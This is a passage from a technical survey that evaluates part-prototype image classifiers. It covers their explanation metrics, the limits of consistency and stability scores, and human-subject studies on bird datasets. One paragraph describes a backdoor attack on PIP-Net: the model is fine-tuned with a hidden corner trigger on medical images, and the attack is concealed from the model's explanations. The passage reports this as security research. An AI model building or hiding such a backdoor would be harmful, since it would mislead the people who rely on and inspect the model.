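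These prototypes still match the vectors of the patches shown, as they do after ordinary projection, but a headlight doesn't explain why a bird is an auklet. So neither this link between patch and vector nor high accuracy establishes that the patch shows the property the model is matching.

The loss is probably small because the prototypes act as reference points. A person can work out a position on a map from the distances to several landmarks, whatever the landmarks look like. Similarly, 2,000 similarity scores may separate the species even if none of the prototypes resembles a bird, as long as the class weights suit the prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek call for work to separate the influence of similarity from that of the weights.

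The experiment doesn't show that the bird patches in an ordinary ProtoViT are misleading. The manipulation requires full access to the model, and anyone who saw the headlights would know something was wrong. Prototypes from other birds would be harder to detect, because a wing beside a wing looks convincing even if the second bird belongs to a species the network wasn't trained to recognise. Baniecki and Biecek warn of visual confirmation bias, the tendency to look for a resemblance and find one. Their pairing of wings with car doors illustrates how easily this happens, although they didn't test it on participants.

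PIP-Net has no projection step, so this substitution doesn't work on it. Baniecki and Biecek attacked it with a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that changes the prediction when a small trigger appears in the image. They fine-tuned PIP-Net on medical images that had a trigger in one corner and the opposite label. To hide the rule, they trained it to keep each triggered image's features close to those of the original. The trigger changed between 75 and 91 per cent of predictions, depending on the backbone and dataset, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.1 to 5.3 points. In examples where the attack succeeded, the explanation didn't mark the trigger. Inspecting every prototype in advance wouldn't have exposed the backdoor, because the images used to illustrate the prototypes contained no triggers.

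### Several patches for one prototype

When a prototype is illustrated with a single patch, the user has to guess which of the patch's properties matter. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, which represents each prototype as a ball in feature space instead of a single point and illustrates it with several training patches that fall inside the ball. If the patches differ in colour but all have a barred belly, the user can infer that the bars matter.

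For ProtoPNet, the similarity between a patch and the ball is

similarity = min{ log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), log((r + 1) / (r + ε)) }

where d is the distance from the patch to the ball's centre and r sets the ball's size. The second term caps the score. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, every patch with a squared distance of 0.1 or less scores 2.4, whereas under the original formula a patch at 0.01 would score 4.6. All the displayed patches therefore count equally, and none is a better picture of the prototype than the others. A patch in a new photograph can still lie outside the ball, in which case its score depends on the distance to a centre that no picture represents.

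Training encourages several prototypes of the correct species to lie close to each image, and penalises large balls. Ma and colleagues then drop any prototype whose ball is empty. They skip projection because the ball already contains real patches. On CUB, the modified ProtoPNet was within 0.6 points of the original's accuracy with all three backbones.

In one example, ProtoPNet's explanation for classifying a bird as a male ruby-throated hummingbird was a patch that included the red throat. The patches from ProtoConcepts suggested a broader pattern of a grey head and a white breast with a red or grey throat between them. But the two networks were trained separately, so the ProtoConcepts patches can't show what ProtoPNet's prototype represented.

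Ma and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which of two species the network had predicted when the probabilities were hidden. Participants chose correctly 62.1 per cent of the time with explanations from ProtoConcepts and 51.5 per cent with those from ProtoPNet, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant, but the test used only ten photographs. The result also doesn't show that participants had identified the property behind each match.

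More patches help only if they vary in the properties that don't matter. Colour and shape are as hard to separate in ten pictures of round red heads as in one, which is why Pach and colleagues consider extra patches insufficient. The patches may also have no single property in common. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) looks for prototypes that mix several concepts by grouping each prototype's strongest patches by similarity. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the viewer to work out the meaning, and that some patterns, such as types of breast tissue in a mammogram, have no everyday name.

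### Evidence that people overlook

Some matches that puzzle people may still be good evidence. Nauta and colleagues cite research in which image networks relied heavily on texture or colour, while people tend to judge similarity by shape. The catbird's dotted pattern is a real feature of the species, and a network that matches it may be detecting a detail missed by a person who sees only something green. A classifier limited to what people readily notice would lose useful information, especially in medicine.

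This objection to Hoffmann and colleagues' requirement is fair. The requirement would fault a network for distinguishing two birds that look identical to a novice, but experts also distinguish such birds, and a novice can learn from them if they say what to look for. It seems more reasonable to require that users can find out the reason for a match, even if they would never have noticed it unaided.

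A pair of pictures often doesn't meet that weaker requirement. Someone who thinks the catbird prototype represents green will wrongly expect a spotted bird of another colour to score low. The explanation then misleads the user about how the network works, even if the network's evidence is sound.

A pattern's usefulness on the training data is also not enough to show that it is sound evidence. The compression marks were also a fine pattern that people barely notice, and they predicted the species very well until the photographs changed. Nauta and colleagues' texture score might not distinguish these marks from the catbird's spots, because a filter that smooths one would probably smooth the other. Testing on photographs from a different source would distinguish them, since the compression marks may disappear while the spots remain. A developer who defends a match on texture should therefore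 be able to name the pattern and show that it still predicts the species in photographs collected elsewhere.

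## Scoring prototypes against labelled object parts

A prototype is easier to understand if it always matches the same part of a bird. The part labels in the CUB bird dataset let researchers check this without asking people for their opinions. Huang and colleagues draw a box around each match, record which labels fall inside it, and use the results to compute two scores, consistency and stability.

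### Consistency and stability

The consistency score measures how many prototypes keep landing on the same part:

1. Enlarge the prototype's activation map to the size of the photograph and find its highest point.
2. Centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on that point.
3. Record which of the 15 part labels lie inside the box.
4. Repeat this for every test photograph of the prototype's species.
5. For each part, divide the number of photographs in which the box contains it by the number in which it is visible.
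6. Count the prototype as consistent if at least one part reaches 0.8.

consistency score = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[maxₖ aⱼₖ ≥ 0.8]

Here M is the number of prototypes, and aⱼₖ is the result of step 5 for prototype j and part k. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a species has ten test photographs, and the crown is visible in all of them. The crown stands for the head here because CUB has no single label for the head. One prototype's box contains the crown in nine photographs, which gives 0.9, so the prototype passes. Another's box contains the crown in seven photographs and only the tail in the other three. Its best result is 0.7, so it fails. If the network had only these two prototypes, its consistency score would be 50 per cent.

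Step 5 leaves out photographs in which a part is hidden, which matters for paired parts such as wings. If five photographs show only the left wing and five show only the right, a prototype that always lands on the visible wing would score 0.5 for each wing over all ten photographs, but it scores 1.0 over the five that show that wing. However, if a part is visible in only one or two photographs, a prototype can pass almost by accident.

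The stability score adds random noise to each photograph and checks whether the box still contains the same labels:

stability score = (1/M) Σⱼ (share of photographs x in which oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ))

The set oⱼ(x) contains the labels inside prototype j's box, and ξ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sets with and without the noise must match exactly. If one prototype keeps the same set in six of ten photographs and another in eight of ten, the score is their average, 70 per cent.

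Some networks share prototypes between species, so Huang and colleagues had to choose which photographs to use for each shared prototype. For ProtoTree they used the 30 photographs that matched the prototype most strongly, and for ProtoPool they used photographs of the species to which the network assigns the prototype most strongly.

### Scores on CUB

Huang and colleagues tested each network with five convolutional backbones, using photographs cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 per cent, so with every backbone at least two thirds of its prototypes were inconsistent. The table gives averages over the five backbones. It includes Deformable ProtoPNet, which builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another.

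| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 16.9% | 23.6% | 71.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 24.2% | 57.6% | 79.1% |
| ProtoPool | 38.7% | 59.0% | 80.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46.6% | 60.1% | 81.4% |
| TesNet | 54.8% | 63.4% | 83.3% |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 51.5% | 61.9% | 83.0% |
| Revised ProtoPNet with score aggregation | 62.5% | 65.4% | 84.1% |
| Revised ProtoPNet with score aggregation and feature alignment | 65.9% | 69.2% | 84.7% |

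The last three rows show Huang and colleagues' own network, which builds on a revised ProtoPNet. The revised version scored 27 points higher on consistency than the original, and the two modules they added to it, score aggregation and feature alignment, raised consistency by another 14 points. The revised ProtoPNet measures similarity with an inner product, as TesNet does, pushes the prototypes of each species apart and uses different training settings. Most of the improvement therefore came from these simpler changes.

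With score aggregation, a prototype adds points only to its own species. In ProtoPNet, a wing prototype for the chipping sparrow has to match that bird's wing but not the almost identical wing of the field sparrow. Score aggregation removes this conflict, so prototypes of different species can represent similar parts. With a VGG-19 backbone, the average number of close counterparts a prototype had among other species' prototypes rose from 7.3 to 10.8.

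Feature alignment deals with the loss of spatial information in deep layers. It measures the similarity between every pair of positions in a shallow layer, where each position still depends mostly on a small area of the photograph. A training penalty then pushes the deep layer towards the same pattern of similarities. This encourages deep features to stay in place, but it doesn't prevent distant pixels from affecting them.

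Later papers have adopted both scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than earlier networks on four backbones, but it uses the base version of Huang and colleagues' network for comparison. If the best earlier results were those in Huang and colleagues' table, their complete network would still have higher consistency on all four backbones.

The backbone has a large effect on these scores. Huang and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's consistency was between 12.3 and 27.3 per cent with DeiT vision transformers. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports between 0.8 and 4.8 per cent with DINO and DINOv2, two families of transformers trained without labels. A consistency score from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for another paper's network if the backbones differ.

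### The claimed link with accuracy

Huang and colleagues report that more accurate networks generally have higher consistency and stability scores. They also find that ProtoPNet classified a species more accurately if more of its prototypes were consistent, and that consistency rose during training. They reason that a network will make mistakes if it compares a head in one photograph with a stomach in another. They conclude that the two scores reconcile interpretability with accuracy.

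Accuracy and consistency often rise together in these results, but that does not mean one causes the other. Training improves a network in many ways, so it could raise both without either affecting the other. In the same paper, however, ProtoTree with a backbone trained on wildlife photographs reached 82.2 per cent accuracy but only 16.4 per cent consistency. Combining five such networks raised accuracy to 87.2 per cent but consistency only to 16.8 per cent.

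Zhu and colleagues provide a more direct test because they removed one component of their network at a time. For each species, they cluster the backbone's patch features and use the average of each cluster as a prototype. They then fine-tune the backbone while holding the prototypes fixed. The table also includes distinctiveness, their measure of how little the boxes of a species' prototypes overlap.

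| Version of Zhu and colleagues' network | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.4% | 83.0% | 96.7% | 91.0% |
| No penalty tying patches to their prototypes | 55.6% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| No fine-tuning | 63.7% | 83.4% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| Background patches left in | 28.4% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 64.3% |
| No constraints on the clusters | 4.1% | 75.5% | 49.5% | 9.3% |

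Removing the penalty lowered consistency by almost 11 points but hardly changed accuracy, while removing fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 13 points and consistency by less than three. The two scores can therefore move separately, even if a design that ruins the prototypes also ruins accuracy. Developers can't rely on accuracy to check whether their prototypes are consistent.

### Purity, distinctiveness and activation precision

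Purity, which PIP-Net's developers introduced, also measures whether a prototype consistently matches the same object part. It is the share of matching patches, taken from the ten training images that best match the prototype, that contain the same labelled part. If eight of the ten patches contain the beak, and no other part appears more often, purity is 0.8. Purity is averaged over all prototypes, so a prototype scoring 0.79 raises the average more than one scoring 0.1, whereas the consistency score counts both as failures. But the ten best matches are the most likely to show the same part, so purity reveals little about weaker matches in ordinary photographs.

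Consistency and purity judge each prototype separately, so a network could do well on both if all its prototypes marked the head. Distinctiveness is meant to detect this repetition. Zhu and colleagues draw a box of fixed size around the best match of each prototype of the correct species, and calculate the overlap of every pair of boxes:

distinctiveness = 1 − average of area(Bₖ ∩ Bₗ) / area(Bₖ ∪ Bₗ)

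The average runs over all pairs of boxes Bₖ and Bₗ in each photograph, then over all test photographs. Suppose a species has three prototypes. Two mark the head and have an overlap of 0.6, while the third marks the tail and overlaps neither. The average overlap is (0.6 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.2, so distinctiveness is 0.8.

The repetition is common. With three prototypes per species and a DINOv2 backbone, Huang and colleagues' network scored 67.8 per cent for consistency but only 25.7 per cent for distinctiveness. ProtoPool had the reverse problem, with 29.8 per cent consistency and 87.6 per cent distinctiveness.

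Zhu and colleagues warn that prototypes scattered over the background can also score well on distinctiveness. They therefore add a comprehensiveness score, which measures how closely the combined regions marked by all of a species' prototypes match the object's outline.

Activation precision asks how much of a prototype's strongest activation lies where it should. Barnett and colleagues introduced it with IAIA-BL, a part-prototype network for mammograms, and compared the activation with areas that radiologists had marked as relevant. For birds, the outline of the whole bird can take the place of the marked area. The original form counts pixels:

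activation precision = |T ∩ R| / |T|

T is the set of most strongly activated pixels, such as the top 5 per cent of the heatmap, and R is the relevant area. ProtoPDebug, a method for correcting prototypes with feedback from people, weights each pixel by its activation a instead:

weighted activation precision = Σ a over T ∩ R / Σ a over T

Suppose T contains 100 pixels, of which 70 lie on the bird and 30 on a branch:

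| Activation of each pixel | Original form | Weighted form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on the bird, 3 on the branch | 70/100 = 70% | 350/440 = 80% |
| 3 on the bird, 5 on the branch | 70/100 = 70% | 210/360 = 58% |

The weighted form distinguishes a heatmap that peaks on the bird from one that peaks on the branch. Activation precision before and after a correction is comparable only if both figures use the same form. They also need the same heatmap method, because it affects which pixels belong to T. ProtoTree's supposed background bias almost disappeared when Xu-Darme and colleagues changed only the heatmap. Activation precision also doesn't show whether a prototype represents one part, since a box can move from head to tail and stay on the bird.

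### Twenty-two metrics and their disagreements

Schlinge and colleagues published their 22 metrics, 13 of them new, as a software library called QuanProto, which is unrelated to the network ProtoQuant. They applied the metrics to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, training each network four times on each of four datasets. They could calculate the metrics that need part labels or object outlines only on CUB, because the other datasets have neither.

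PIP-Net performed best overall. Its prototypes marked the most clearly separated places, changed least when the researchers altered brightness, colour and sharpness, and entered the class scores in the simplest way. But on CUB, more of its highlighted area fell on the background than ProtoPNet's. ProtoPNet did better on this measure, which checks only whether the highlighted area falls on the bird, even though Schlinge and colleagues concluded that its prototypes mostly captured low-level features such as colour and simple shapes, not meaningful parts.

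Two metrics of background use also gave different results. Background overlap, the share of the highlighted area that lies outside the object, varied between networks. It equals 100 per cent minus the original form of activation precision if R is the object's outline. The other metric, the average activation inside the object minus the average outside it, was almost the same for all networks. This can happen because the averages don't reflect the size of each area. If every highlighted pixel has an activation of 0.6, the difference is zero whether the background makes up 10 per cent of the highlighted area or half of it. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that showing only the top 5 per cent of pixels made the activations unusually uniform.

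Robustness tests also gave conflicting results. When the photograph changed, ProtoPool's strongest match often moved a long way, while the overall pattern in the similarity map stayed fairly stable. Huang and colleagues' box follows the strongest match, so their stability score could fall sharply in such a case. Pruning ProtoPNet made its prototype rankings slightly more stable on CUB and Stanford Cars, but did not make its class scores more stable.

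PIP-Net's part consistency was only slightly better than that of the other networks, and Schlinge and colleagues note that it was well below the purity reported in the original PIP-Net paper. Several differences could explain the gap. Purity uses the ten best training images, while Schlinge and colleagues used the whole test set. They also gave PIP-Net a 7 by 7 feature map instead of its original 28 by 28, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide instead of 8 pixels.

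Their version of consistency may itself explain part of the gap. It has no pass mark, and averages the coverage of the different parts:

consistency (QuanProto) = (1/K) Σₖ lₖ

K is the number of parts, and lₖ is the percentage recorded for part k. If lₖ is the percentage of photographs in which the box contains the part, and the average includes all 15 parts, a prototype that always marks only the beak scores 1/15, or 7 per cent. A box that always contains five parts scores 33 per cent. On that reading, low scores wouldn't support Schlinge and colleagues' conclusion that prototypes capture several parts at once, because a prototype that marks only one part would also score low. Either way, the figures aren't comparable with Huang and colleagues' scores, which have the same name.

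### How far the boxes and labels can be trusted

Huang and colleagues' box covers 5,184 pixels, about a tenth of a 224 by 224 photograph and five times the area of one grid square. Seven of the 15 labels are on or next to the head: the beak, crown, forehead, throat, nape and two eyes. A single box can easily contain four or five of them. A prototype that matches the beak in half of the photographs and the crown in the other half can pass because the forehead is in the box every time. The consistency score can show that a prototype matches the head, but not that it matches only one part of it.

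Large parts create the opposite problem, because each label is a single point. If a prototype always matches the tip of a long wing, the label in the middle of the wing may lie more than 36 pixels from the centre of the box. The prototype would then fail despite marking the same place in every photograph.

The stability score is sensitive to labels near the edge of the box. Suppose the box contains the crown, forehead and beak, with the beak two pixels inside the edge. If noise moves the box three pixels, the beak may fall outside it, and the match would then count as unstable even though a user would hardly notice the change. A box in the middle of a plain belly could move much further without gaining or losing a label.

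Huang and colleagues tested a version of the score that avoids this problem by comparing the boxes themselves. A match is stable if the overlap between the old and new boxes, divided by their combined area, is at least 0.8, which allows a sideways shift of up to eight pixels. They also tried noise designed to move the match. The table gives the results with a ResNet-34 backbone:

| Network | Same labels, random noise | Overlapping boxes | Same labels, designed noise |
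|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6% | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8% | 35.1% | 26.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0% | 41.4% | 36.5% |
| ProtoPool | 57.6% | 38.5% | 39.9% |
| TesNet | 65.4% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' complete network | 72.1% | 70.4% | 60.8% |

The order of the networks hardly changes, which supports using the score to rank them. The absolute scores are less reliable, because ProtoPNet's falls by almost 19 points when the boxes themselves have to overlap. In at least that share of cases, the labels stayed the same even though the box had moved noticeably.

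Empty boxes may be a more serious weakness. If a box contains no labels either before or after the noise, the two sets match and the formula counts the prototype as stable. A prototype that always marks the sky could therefore get a perfect stability score, so stability means little unless consistency is also reasonably high. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. Their version without constraints on the clusters identified only 9 per cent of the birds, yet had a stability of 75.5 per cent. ProtoPNet with the larger DINOv2 backbone and three prototypes per species had a stability of 68.4 per cent and a consistency of 0.8, and its strongest activations mostly lay outside the bird in their example pictures.

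Some useful prototypes have no labelled part to match. A prototype for fine barring might match the breast in four photographs, the tail in three and a wing in three. Its highest score for any one part would be about 0.4, so it would fail the consistency test even if it found the same barring every time. The spotted catbird prototype that Nauta and colleagues traced to a dotted texture could fail for the same reason. A low consistency score may therefore mean that a prototype represents nothing in particular, or that it represents a colour or texture found all over the bird.

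Few datasets have the labels that these scores require, so most of what researchers know about the consistency of prototypes still comes from images of birds. Besides the bird dataset CUB, Huang and colleagues used PartImageNet, which has 24,095 images in 158 categories and labels for 41 kinds of part. ProtoPNet's consistency there was 10.6 to 27.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 to 55.3 per cent for their own network, the same ranking as on CUB. On Stanford Cars they could report only accuracy.

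### High scores without faithfulness

None of these scores measures whether the marked region produced the similarity score. Consistency and stability depend only on where the activation map peaks and which labels lie nearby. A prototype whose peak always fell on a bird's head would have perfect consistency even if most of the evidence came from the tail.

A prototype can consistently match the same object part even when the patch it highlights is not a faithful explanation of its score. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) make the prototypes compete at every position of the feature map, so that a strong match with one prototype weakens the matches with the others. This should help each prototype match a different part. They describe the image patch at the strongest position as the exact evidence behind the prototype's contribution. But the backbone is an ordinary convolutional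 network, so the value at that position can depend on pixels far outside the patch.

Tomczyk and colleagues measured part scores and faithfulness for the same classifiers. For the rank correlation in the table, they removed parts of the bird and compared the effect with the contribution stated in the explanation. The deletion gain measures how much better the result of a deletion test is when they removed parts in order of stated contribution rather than at random.

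| Classifier | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Rank correlation | Deletion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.5% | 54.6% | 64.5% | 0.17 | 10.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 23.4% | 68.0% | 79.2% | 0.14 | 3.2 |
| ProtoViT | 30.0% | 71.5% | 89.5% | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| PDiscoFormer | 49.2% | 70.9% | 94.8% | 0.34 | 12.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 63.0% | 79.3% | 93.1% | 0.23 | 9.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | 67.8% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 0.94 | 15.7 |

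Zhu and colleagues' model has a consistency of 63.0 per cent, but its claimed contributions have a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the actual effects. ProtoPNet's consistency is 60 points lower, yet its correlation is just 0.06 lower and its deletion gain is slightly higher. Someone who chose Zhu and colleagues' model for its consistent parts would learn little from its explanations about what happens when a part is missing.

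IsoPartFormer leads the table on both consistency and faithfulness, and among the other five classifiers, the two most consistent also have the highest correlations. But six classifiers with different backbones and designs are too few to establish whether consistency and faithfulness are related.

Versions of a single model give clearer evidence. While building IsoPartFormer, Tomczyk and colleagues compared its parts with CUB's labels using two standard measures of how well two groupings agree, normalised mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI):

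| Version with a frozen backbone | NMI | ARI | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 60.0 | 31.5 | 0.53 |
| Isolated parts | 60.0 | 31.5 | 0.85 |
| Isolated parts, refined through smaller sub-parts | 68.6 | 51.0 | 0.85 |

Isolation made the explanations more faithful without changing how well the parts fitted the labels. Refining the parts then made them fit the labels much better, but the explanations were no more faithful. The second comparison is less conclusive because NMI and ARI measure how well the smallest sub-parts fit the labels, while the explanations assign contributions to the larger parts that contain them. The first comparison doesn't have this problem, since both versions use the same parts.

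## Testing explanations on people

A network can score well against labelled bird parts even if nobody who looks at its explanations understands them. To find out whether people do, researchers need participants, and the result depends on what they ask. Studies of prototype networks have used five kinds of question:

| Question | Correct answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do these two patches look alike? | None | Plausibility of the match |
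| Does this prototype show one thing? | None for a rating; the model's own match if participants must find the prototype in a new image | Plausibility for a rating; understanding of the prototype for a search |
| Is the prediction right? | The true class | Whether the explanation helps people catch mistakes |
| What will the model predict? | The model's output | Understanding of the model (simulatability) |
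| How well do you understand the model? | None | Felt understanding, which is closer to plausibility |

Ratings have no correct answer, so they can't show when a participant is confident but mistaken. Asking participants whether a prediction is right gives answers that can be scored, but it tests how useful the explanation is rather than how well they understand the model. For example, if a network mistakes one sparrow for an almost identical species, a faithful explanation may show two heads that look alike, and someone who understands it perfectly may still accept the wrong species.

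### Accepting a prediction, or choosing between four

Kim, Meister and colleagues were the first to test ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on people, in *HIVE* (2022). For comparison, they included GradCAM, which draws a heatmap for an ordinary network after it has made its prediction, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image. Each of their 19 Mechanical Turk studies had 50 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They mainly used photographs from CUB, because few people can tell its 200 bird species apart. They also hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

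In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and state on a four-point scale how confident they are that it is right or wrong. Five of the ten predictions are right, so guessing gives 50 per cent. In the distinction task, participants see explanations for four species side by side and choose the correct species, so guessing gives 25 per cent. For ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, this task used only photographs that the network had classified correctly. These are the results on CUB, with the last column limited to such photographs for all four methods:

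| Method | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Chose the correct species out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong.

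The evidence that explanations caused this trust is weaker than the conclusion suggests. No group judged the predictions without explanations, because the species names were hidden and there would have been nothing to judge. Some participants may have assumed that an AI system is usually right. For ProtoPNet, the spread between participants gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 43 to 64 per cent around the 53.6 per cent figure, so people may have done no better or worse than guessing on its mistakes. ProtoTree's interval, about 53 to 73 per cent, is above 50 per cent.

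The difference between the first two columns shows how much participants could learn from an explanation. It is 20 points for ProtoPNet and only 3 for ProtoTree. The ProtoPNet in the study was 79.9 per cent accurate. If people responded in the same way to all of its predictions, about 84 per cent of the predictions they accepted would be right, 4 points more than if they accepted everything. About 70 per cent of the predictions they rejected would also be right. For ProtoTree, which was 81.7 per cent accurate, about 82 per cent of accepted predictions would be right, so reading the explanations would hardly help.

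Even ProtoPNet's advantage over GradCAM in this task may have little to do with prototypes. A ProtoPNet explanation includes photographs of the predicted species, while a GradCAM heatmap doesn't. The supplementary material for *HIVE* reports a second version of the GradCAM study in which participants also saw three example photographs of the predicted species. Their accuracy, averaged over the model's right and wrong predictions, was 60.0 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent without the photographs and 59.8 per cent for ProtoPNet.

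On photographs that the networks had classified correctly, GradCAM did much better than ProtoPNet in the distinction task, but the displays weren't equivalent. The researchers put the four GradCAM heatmaps on a common scale, so participants could favour the most intense one. For ProtoPNet, they removed the similarity scores, activation maps, class weights and totals, and shuffled the order of the prototypes. Participants had to judge from the pictures alone, so ProtoPNet's 54.5 per cent is more informative about whether pictures of matches are useful.

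The two GradCAM questions also show why correctness and simulatability need separate tests. When the network was wrong, participants identified the correct species 26.4 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, but identified the network's prediction 53.6 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants to identify the network's prediction for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree. Because their distinction task used only correct predictions from those networks, the results don't show whether participants understood the network or just recognised the bird.

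Participants seem to have done poorly with ProtoTree because they found it hard to judge whether a prototype was present in the photograph, not because decision trees confused them. When the researchers gave them a simple tree for classifying fruit, they answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about it correctly. In a version of the agreement task where participants picked the first step of the tree they disagreed with, accuracy was still only 52.8 per cent. In the distinction task, participants made the last two decisions about prototypes themselves and got both right 33.8 per cent of the time. If the two decisions were equally hard, participants got each one right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

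### People's similarity ratings and the model's

Participants in the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree studies also rated each match from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. This correlation quantifies the semantic gap that Hoffmann and colleagues had shown with altered photographs.

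The evidence for ProtoPNet is less clear. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12). They infer a gap between people and the network from the lack of a significant negative correlation. A negative correlation would indicate agreement if they numbered the matches from 1 for the strongest. The p-values are consistent with ten data points, probably one for each position in a list of ten prototypes. With so few points, even −0.52 could be due to chance, but it could equally reflect moderate agreement. ProtoTree's result is better evidence of a gap because its correlation is close to zero.

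In the ProtoPNet studies, participants chose the species whose prototypes looked most like the bird, as the network does. They gave matches an average rating of 2.9 for species they judged correct, and 2.0 or 2.1 for species they judged incorrect. However, the similarities they saw differed from those the network computed.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they did. After the distinction task on CUB, those who saw BagNet's explanations rated their understanding at 4.0, where 4 means good, and those who saw GradCAM's rated theirs at 3.5. Yet the GradCAM group had chosen the correct species 49 per cent of the time and the BagNet group 39 per cent, counting both right and wrong predictions by the classifiers. Across all the studies, the average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.5 when participants learned their scores. Several wrote that they had expected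 to do better, and none wrote that they had expected to do worse.

Participants still valued the explanations. In the last question, they stated how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, they wanted 6.2 points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more for a high-risk use such as driving. This shows that people like to have explanations, but it doesn't measure whether the explanations helped them.

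### Judging the prototype and the match separately

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, make several criticisms of *HIVE*:

- It tested only two part-prototype networks, on one dataset.
- It asked for ratings on a scale, which people interpret differently.
- It judged prototypes by species although the participants probably didn't know the species.
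- It drew rectangles, which can cover much more than the area that matched.
- It grouped prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, which isn't how the networks decide.

Most of these objections are fair, though the one about scales matters less for the distinction task, where participants make a choice. Hiding the scores was also reasonable, because participants who see them can answer without looking at the pictures.

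In their own study, Davoodi and colleagues replaced ratings with choices between pairs. They compared ProtoPNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet, ProtoPool and SPARROW, a variant of ProtoPNet trained to make its prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. As a baseline they added ACE, a method that finds recurring concepts by grouping similar pieces of images and isn't itself a classifier. They used CUB, Stanford Cars and seven kinds of cats, dogs and related animals from ImageNet. All the networks had a ResNet-18 backbone. They outlined the area where the activation was above 70 per cent instead of drawing a rectangle.

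To measure prototype interpretability, they showed two prototypes from different methods and asked which was better. A good patch, according to the instructions, contains "relevant and identifying regions/parts of the subject, and only such regions/parts". A second version of the experiment added the options "Both" and "None", so that it could show how many prototypes people found acceptable and not only which they preferred. The test of prototype-query similarity worked the same way, except that each option was a prototype beside the region it matched in a new photograph. These are the results with "Both" and "None" allowed:

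| Method | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

For every network, people found most prototypes sensible but rejected most matches. The contrast was clearest for TesNet. Almost all of its prototypes looked good on their own, but more than half of its matches did not convince anyone who compared the two regions. An explanation of the form "this looks like that" depends on the match, so good-looking prototypes are weak evidence that the explanations will make sense.

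Later designs didn't reliably improve on the original, ProtoPNet. When participants had to choose one of two matches, they chose ProtoPNet's 64.5 per cent of the time, more often than any other method's except TesNet's (71.9 per cent). They chose ProtoPNet's matches over TesNet's in 50.4 per cent of comparisons between the two. They chose SPARROW's only 43.9 per cent of the time overall, although its developers had designed it for semantically coherent prototypes.

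People may reject some matches because the outlines are wrong. Each outline comes from the activation map, which can mark the wrong pixels, so two regions may look different because the map missed the feature they share. A low figure in this test can therefore come from heatmaps that mark the wrong place, from networks that find similarities people don't see, or from both.

### Finding the prototype in a new photograph

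A person who understands what a prototype represents should be able to find it in other images. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its method learns a shared dictionary of 1,024 prototypes without class labels. For each image, it selects at most 16 of them and assigns every position to exactly one of those. The paper compared the method with PIP-Net and with CFM, which draws its concepts from a network trained on images and text.

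The participants were 120 native English speakers recruited through the platform Clickworker. Each answered two kinds of question, 21 of each kind (seven per method), in random order and without knowing which method had produced the pictures. In one kind, participants rated from 1 to 5 how consistently a prototype captured the same object part. In the other, they saw a prototype and chose which of four marked regions in a new image corresponded to it.

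Participants rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than those of PIP-Net and CFM (p < 0.001). They found the right region 69 per cent of the time with DisParQ, 60 per cent with PIP-Net and 53 per cent with CFM, while guessing would give 25 per cent. If participants guessed evenly among the four regions whenever they didn't recognise a prototype, they recognised about 59, 47 and 37 per cent of the prototypes, respectively.

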